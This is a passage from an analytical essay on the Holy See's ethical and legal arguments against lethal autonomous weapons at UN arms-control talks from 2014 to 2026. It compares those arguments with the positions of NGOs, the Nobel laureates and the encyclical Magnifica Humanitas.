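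Pax Christi International kept up this work after Tomasi left Geneva. In May 2023 it joined fourteen other Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations in a new appeal to the CCW, *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (Pax Christi International, 2023). By then the fifteen organisations wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control.

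### The Nobel laureates' appeal

The laureates issued their appeal on 12 May 2014, the day before the talks opened. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, released it as chair of the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women laureates. *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (Nobel Women's Initiative, 2014) gives the text and lists 20 signatories, 14 individuals and six organisations. The individuals included Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi and the former presidents Lech Wałęsa of Poland and F.W. de Klerk of South Africa. The organisations included Amnesty International and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament group.

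The laureates "whole-heartedly" embraced the goal of a pre-emptive ban and applauded the Campaign by name. They set out supporters' arguments that such weapons keep soldiers out of danger, do not get tired or frightened, and may cost less than systems with crews. But they warned that "leaving the killing to machines" could make wars easier to start and shift the harm onto civilians, and they expected a new arms race. They doubted that robots could meet the legal tests of distinction and proportionality, and pointed out that robots lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing. They also asked whether the commander, the robot's maker or the company that wrote its software would be responsible for an unlawful attack. They drew much of this from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* and the report by Christof Heyns.

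The appeal had close ties to the Campaign. The Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash both sat on the Campaign's steering committee, and Amnesty International spoke at the talks as a member. The appeal also brought in prominent people from outside the disarmament movement, including Wałęsa and de Klerk. Sources differ slightly on how many signed. A month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) counted "more than 20" and named Betty Williams, a 1976 laureate from Northern Ireland. She does not appear in the original release or in *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, the copy posted by the Irish peace group Afri.

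The Holy See has never won the prize, so it could not sign the appeal. It could have welcomed it, but none of the statements and papers that its Geneva mission published from 2014 to 2016 mentions it. Tomasi very probably knew of the appeal, since Jody Williams presented it to the meeting he was attending. She probably spoke with the other NGOs after lunch on the first day, after he had spoken. That would explain why he did not mention the appeal on 13 May, but not why he left it out in November or the following April.

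The press did not connect the two either. *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems* (Wooden, 2014), a Catholic News Service report on Tomasi's speech, did not mention the laureates or the Campaign. Global News' *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on 'killer robots'* covered the appeal without mentioning the Holy See. The Campaign's report on the week records both as separate events, without linking them. Tutu links the laureates to the religious campaign because he signed both the appeal and the interfaith declaration. However, he was an Anglican archbishop and did not represent the Catholic Church.

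The Vatican did work directly with Nobel laureates in July 2026, when it hosted 30 of them and about 20 leading AI researchers at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. The meeting ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). This was a different initiative on a different subject, so it is not evidence of a link in 2014.

### Signs of influence

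Tomasi made his main arguments six months before the laureates' appeal, so he did not get them from the laureates. In his *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), he said that machines cannot make moral judgments. Speaking mainly about drones, he also warned of blurred accountability, a lower threshold for war and the spread of the technology. He could have read *Losing Humanity* or the Heyns report, since both came out before his statement, but he did not cite them.

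His vocabulary is a better clue. The 2013 statement does not contain the word "meaningful", but he used it repeatedly in May 2014. In the months between, the Campaign had made meaningful human control one of its central messages, at the suggestion of the NGO Article 36. Tomasi's delegation may well have picked up the word from the campaigners, but it could also have done so from other diplomats, since at least nine states stressed the same idea that week. Delegations easily picked up each other's phrases. Pakistan, which spoke before Tomasi on 13 May, also warned of an "accountability vacuum". By April 2015 the mission preferred "effective control" to the NGOs' phrase.

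The Holy See moved to an explicit request for prohibition between May 2014 and April 2015, the change that mattered most to the Campaign. The Campaign had been pressing every government for this, and La Rochefoucauld's account makes it plausible that the Campaign had some influence. But Tomasi gave his own, largely philosophical reasons in 2015 and credited nobody else with the change.

There is even less evidence that the Holy See influenced the Campaign, which had settled on a pre-emptive ban at its launch in April 2013, seven months before Tomasi first spoke on the subject. The Holy See gave the Campaign a respected name to quote to other governments, and the Campaign still uses it. After Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) told undecided states to take the Vatican's view into account. The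 Holy See gained a wider readership for its papers and an ally in asking for longer and more formal talks. Its small mission could also send someone to the Campaign's side events to hear roboticists and lawyers, although no attendance list shows that it did.

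## Where the Holy See's reasons differed from those of the NGOs

In May 2014, Tomasi and the Campaign's members both argued that people must keep the decision to kill, that nobody could properly be held responsible for a machine's unlawful killing, that autonomous weapons would spread, and that these weapons would make wars easier to start.

Tomasi expected autonomous weapons to proliferate because small states and armed groups, which probably could not develop them, could copy a large state's without much difficulty. He accepted that governments may protect their own soldiers, but casualties and "tales of horror" make a war politically damaging at home, and he did not want to lose that deterrent to going to war. According to Wareham, Nils Melzer, a legal expert at the talks, replied that any weapon can lower the attacker's risk and that states have a duty to settle disputes peacefully anyway.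 Melzer's comparison with other weapons is fair, but states have broken that duty too often for it to offer much reassurance.

The two sides differed more over why a human being has to decide.

### Whether obeying the law would be enough

In the speech that Vatican Radio published in 2014, Tomasi accepted that engineers might one day build a weapon that technically complied with distinction and proportionality. He said this would not be enough, because people would still have no meaningful part in the decision to kill. He believed such decisions need moral reasoning, and that moral reasoning is more than a set of algorithms. In April 2015 he told the CCW it had to go beyond IHL, and recalled that people had sometimes used just war theory to justify immoral conflicts.

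Tomasi also used the legal argument, saying in 2014 that the weapons lacked the human qualities they would need to comply with international humanitarian law. In 2016 his mission supposed that a machine might be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, but still denied that it could apply the principle of proportionality, which involves "unquantifiable concepts".

Human Rights Watch and Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired ICRAC, put more weight than the Holy See did on the weapons' inability to comply with the laws of war. At the 2014 talks, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch called this inability "a major problem" and said that new law was the best solution. Sharkey said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for machines to tell civilians from combatants. He also said that proportionality requires an experienced commander's judgment, because there is no numerical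 way to balance military advantage against civilian lives.

Other campaigners were closer to Tomasi. Peter Asaro argued that a machine cannot consider the value of a human life. Thomas Nash of Article 36 said that the principles of humanity behind the law require people to reason morally about individual attacks. By April 2018 Human Rights Watch was telling the CCW that ethical and moral concerns "trump all". The two sides therefore differed in emphasis, but also in how they used the moral argument. Human Rights Watch tied it to the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Tomasi did not cite the clause in 2014 or 2015, and instead presented ethics as a further test that a lawful weapon could fail.

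Three academics made the opposing case in May 2014. Their arguments are known here through summaries by Wareham, who was campaigning against their position. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that properly designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. He thought a ban was premature, but he supported a moratorium and opposed deploying any weapon that could not comply with IHL. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, assumed that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants, and pointed out that machines do not commit rape. Heather Roff of ICRAC answered that rape is often state policy. Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School said that existing law was adequate and that banning the weapons in advance might have moral drawbacks, since the weapons could reduce mistakes. He also denied that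 complying with IHL inherently requires human judgment.

These objections are strongest against the argument that machines cannot comply, because a good enough machine would refute it. Tomasi had already supposed, for the sake of argument, that the machine complied, so they do not refute him. But if Arkin was right, Tomasi's rule that only people may decide would lead to the deaths of some civilians whom a machine would have spared. The American delegation asked how fewer civilian deaths would change the ethical calculation.

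The mission objected to the calculation itself in its 2015 paper, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted. It wrote that designers of "moral machines" often choose a utilitarian ethics because it can be turned into algorithms, and that they then have to put a number on the value of a person. That is a reasonable criticism of the software, but it does not explain why civilians should accept a higher risk of being killed by a human decision. Tomasi neither accepted some extra deaths nor showed that there would be none, although anyone who shares his view has to do one or the other.

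### Prudence

The Holy See drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas to explain what machines lack. In their tradition, prudence is the virtue of applying general knowledge to a particular case, and people acquire it through experience. The mission wrote in 2015 that a prudent person interprets the rule by asking what it is for and the situation by seeing which of its features matter. It compared this to the work of a judge, who has to fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between norms and decide what vague terms mean. A judge must sometimes break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

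Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint have orders to fire at any car that does not stop. A car rolls slowly through, with the driver waving and a woman in labour on the back seat. A prudent soldier holds fire, although the order makes no exception. Sharkey makes a similar point about the experienced commander, but he bases it on the lack of a common measure and does not rely on a theory of virtue.

The argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now. The mission was thinking mainly of programs that draw conclusions from formal rules. It also considered machines that learn, but could not see how anyone would choose which past situations they should remember. Developers of large language models did not have to choose case by case, because they trained the models on enormous quantities of text. In 2026 such models routinely interpret an instruction in light of its purpose and suggest exceptions that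 its author did not foresee. Given a written description of the checkpoint, a current model would very probably advise the soldiers not to shoot. A machine may therefore still be able to act as a prudent person would, even though prudence is difficult to write down as rules.

Good advice on a written case is poor evidence of how a weapon would perform, because the weapon would have to detect the woman through a dirty windscreen within seconds, possibly while an enemy tried to deceive it. The mission could also reply that it had warned against replacing prudence with "formal imitations" that are not its equivalent. Engineers can test that claim if it means that the imitations would fail in hard cases. But if it means that even a perfect imitation would not count as prudence, the argument no longer depends on what machines can do, but on Tomasi's view that killing by a machine is wrong even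 when it is lawful.

The mission's argument from prudence is stronger when combined with its concern about control. A weapon that always follows its rules will sometimes kill when a prudent soldier would not, but one that can depart from them may do something its user never prescribed, which is the loss of effective control that the Holy See wanted to prohibit. The mission did not combine the two points. In 2016 it wrote that even autonomous machines lack creativity, which is hard to reconcile with its 2015 definition of autonomous weapons as machines that innovate.

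At the 2014 talks, Israel suggested programming the weapon to hold fire and wait for a person's instructions when the situation is unclear. This would work only if the weapon could recognise an unclear situation and still reach its operator. It would also put a person back in charge of the hard cases, which would give the Holy See much of what it was asking for.

### The face of the other

In his April 2015 address, Tomasi cited the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens conscience and responsibility. His mission applied the idea to war in a longer paper. It argued that people on the ground can be moved by suffering and may find a chance to start talking again, whereas armed machines are insensitive to suffering, "like psychopaths". To the expected objection that software could detect emotions and mimic empathy, the mission answered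 that empathy means being touched oneself by another's misery. In 2016 it added that this requires a body.

The laureates made the point more plainly by appealing to compassion. Asaro put it in legal terms, saying that the laws of war are based on recognising the people who are about to lose their lives.

The appeal to the face counts against killing at a distance, whoever or whatever chooses the target, rather than against autonomy in particular. An artillery crew shelling a target 20 kilometres away and a submarine crew launching a missile see no faces, yet human beings make both decisions. Emotions also lead soldiers to commit atrocities, which is why Melzer and Israel both counted a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. The mission admitted that vengeance can drive soldiers to "terrible abuses", but replied that an officer well trained in the law and sensitive to human values can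 make a war less barbaric. The mission was comparing the machine with a good officer, while Arkin was comparing it with soldiers as they are.

Tomasi had also said in 2014 that studies of soldiers' experiences support the view that human beings are "innately averse to taking life". He did not name the studies in the text published by Vatican Radio. The best-known evidence comes from *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall wrote that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in combat had fired their weapons. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, relied on Marshall's evidence in *On Killing* (1995). But the historian Roger Spiller, writing in 1988, found no sign that Marshall had collected the data systematically, and an officer who accompanied Marshall did not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Even an accurate figure would not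 prove an aversion to killing, since soldiers also hold fire because they are afraid or cannot see a target.

Tomasi therefore stated the claim more confidently than this evidence allows. But his argument requires only that some soldiers sometimes refuse to kill when they could, which is not in serious dispute.

### Intention and the accountability gap

Tomasi's position on responsibility became more moderate. In 2014 he said that autonomous weapons would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. In 2015 he said that overall responsibility would "clearly" fall on the authority that used the weapon, but that the authority could always blame bugs, technical failures or scrambled communications. In its paper, the mission cited the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another is treated as acting himself. It also warned that the hope of impunity could encourage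 governments to use the weapons. The later version is easier to defend because it requires only that those responsible could escape blame.

Human Rights Watch attributed the accountability gap to limits on what courts can do. *Mind the Gap*, published a week before Tomasi's 2015 address, argued that punishing a robot would be pointless. A court could convict a commander who deliberately used one to commit a crime. But commanders usually answer for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act, and they might not be able to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do. Victims who sued the manufacturer would face legal immunities and difficulty proving a defect.

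Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, argued at the 2014 talks that there was no accountability gap. He said that the decisive moment is the launch of the attack, and that the law would still apply to both the programmer and the commander. ICRAC replied that the launch is not the final decision if the machine then makes its own decisions.

Tomasi's further point concerned intention, through the doctrine of double effect. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

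- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
- The good is important enough to justify the harm.

On this view, an air force may bomb an arms factory knowing that some neighbours will probably die, but it may not kill the neighbours to frighten the rest of the town. The two attacks could cause the same number of deaths, but they differ in what the attackers intend. Tomasi said that today's robotics and computers cannot easily capture intention, which matters in both law and ethics.

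Marauhn's answer applies here too, since the commander who launches the weapon has intentions even if the weapon does not. But a commander can hardly weigh the harm of an attack without knowing its target, place or time. He can foresee nearly everything that matters if the weapon will search an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but not if it will roam a city for a week. Double effect is therefore a good reason to limit how much is undecided when the commander launches the weapon, but it does not by itself rule out every weapon that selects its own targets.

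A change in the law could fix part of the problem Human Rights Watch described, for example by making states or manufacturers pay compensation without proof of fault. It would not meet Tomasi's concern, because they could pay even if no one had weighed the victims' deaths beforehand.

### Power and peace

The Holy See also distrusted the motives for building the weapons. Tomasi said in 2015 that armed robots fascinate people and may have more to do with "a desire of omnipotence" than with the needs of a just defence. He included "augmented soldiers", who use technology such as powered exoskeletons to raise their perception, thinking or performance beyond normal levels. His mission wrote that people show their humanity when they restrain their own power, and that this restraint opens the way to reconciliation. In the 2017 volume, the mission's staff accepted devices that help disabled people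 walk or soldiers carry heavy loads, but opposed augmentation that would turn a soldier into a "cyber puppet" without freedom to decide.

The Holy See's concern with motives had no real counterpart in the Campaign's demand, which concerned what a weapon does. A government could want the weapons for sound defensive reasons and still build something unacceptable, or it could be fascinated by a harmless machine. Motives are also difficult to establish. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, told the 2014 meeting that armed forces had two main reasons for taking people out of the loop, speed and the loss of communications, both of which are ordinary military problems.

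In its 2016 paper the mission argued that autonomous weapons would fail even at their intended purpose. It wrote that since the 1950s advanced weapons had never resolved a conflict against determined groups who knew the terrain. Terrorists who used crude methods and were ready to die had got past sophisticated defences. The mission argued that autonomous weapons would bring false security, and that peace had to come from justice, political participation and respect for minorities. In 2015 it had warned that a victor who kept armed robots above a defeated population would make a lasting peace harder.

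A French officer, Olivier Madiot, gave this argument some support at the 2014 talks. He thought armed forces were very unlikely to use autonomous weapons in populated areas, where troops need contact with people to win them over. But the history concerns insurgency and terrorism, and is weak evidence about wars between states, in which such weapons might stop an invasion or sink a fleet. The argument would also apply to tanks and fighter aircraft, so it supports disarmament in general, while the Campaign wanted a treaty that governments could sign without giving up their other weapons.

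### Drones

The disagreement had its clearest practical effect on armed drones flown by remote pilots. In November 2013 Tomasi said that large populations lived in constant fear of drone strikes and that secrecy made it hard to verify compliance with the law. He did not think having a human operator was enough, because operators might lack the training or time to make sound ethical decisions. He also cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered what the military called burnout.

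In *Remarks on the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones*, Father Abi Ghanem explained that the delegation had concentrated on drones because the CCW was already going to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. He said it would be "counterproductive" to put drones aside, since they "already kill". In November 2014 Tomasi told the parties that their mandate on autonomous weapons did not excuse them from discussing drones, and that there was still time to do so before drones became a greater source of instability. The parties renewed the mandate without adding drones to it.

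The Campaign's demand excluded these drones by definition, because a pilot chooses the target. There was probably also a tactical reason. Scharre told the 2014 meeting that 23 countries were developing armed drones. It was therefore too late for a pre-emptive ban, and including drones would have turned many of the governments whose votes the Campaign needed against it. Leaving them out did not imply approval. Human Rights Watch, for example, had published a critical investigation of American strikes in Yemen in October 2013.

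Neither Tomasi nor the Campaign asked for a ban on drones. But Tomasi's objections to distance, dehumanisation and easier wars apply to remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, whereas the Campaign's central objection applies only when nobody exercises real judgment over the attack.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

The Holy See has continued to argue that law is not enough. In May 2025 it called human control a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability. In February 2026 it told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, that the weaponisation of AI was a main cause of a moral crisis, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

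Pope Leo XIV gave several of the older arguments greater authority by including them in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, which is one of the highest forms of papal teaching and ranks well above a diplomat's speech. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes the main passages in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo wrote that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concluded that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. This reasoning combines the arguments from prudence, responsibility and the face of the other, and does not depend on how well a machine performs.

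According to Human Rights Watch, Leo also required control over lethal force to be "effective, self-aware and responsible". Tomasi had used the word "effective" in 2015, and "self-aware" excludes a machine that merely behaves correctly. Leo wanted responsibility to be clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision. This addresses the worry about officials who blame a malfunction, and is close to what the NGOs were asking for.

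The Holy See's suspicion of power now extends to AI as a whole, whereas Tomasi had spoken about armed robots and augmented soldiers. At the launch, Leo said that AI must be "disarmed" and freed from the logics that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death" (Arms Control Association, *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, 2026). In October he said that "machines are tools, not persons" (Constantin, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*, 2026). The mission's staff had made a similar point in 2017, when they warned against giving robots an "electronic personality" in law.

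A lawyer can accept much of this without accepting the theology. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law.

It remains unclear whether the Holy See's objection extends to remotely piloted drones. Pope Leo wrote that any technology that makes it easier to attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. Read literally, that includes piloted drones. The US bishops, however, distinguish them from autonomous weapons because human operators control them, and the Campaign made the same distinction.
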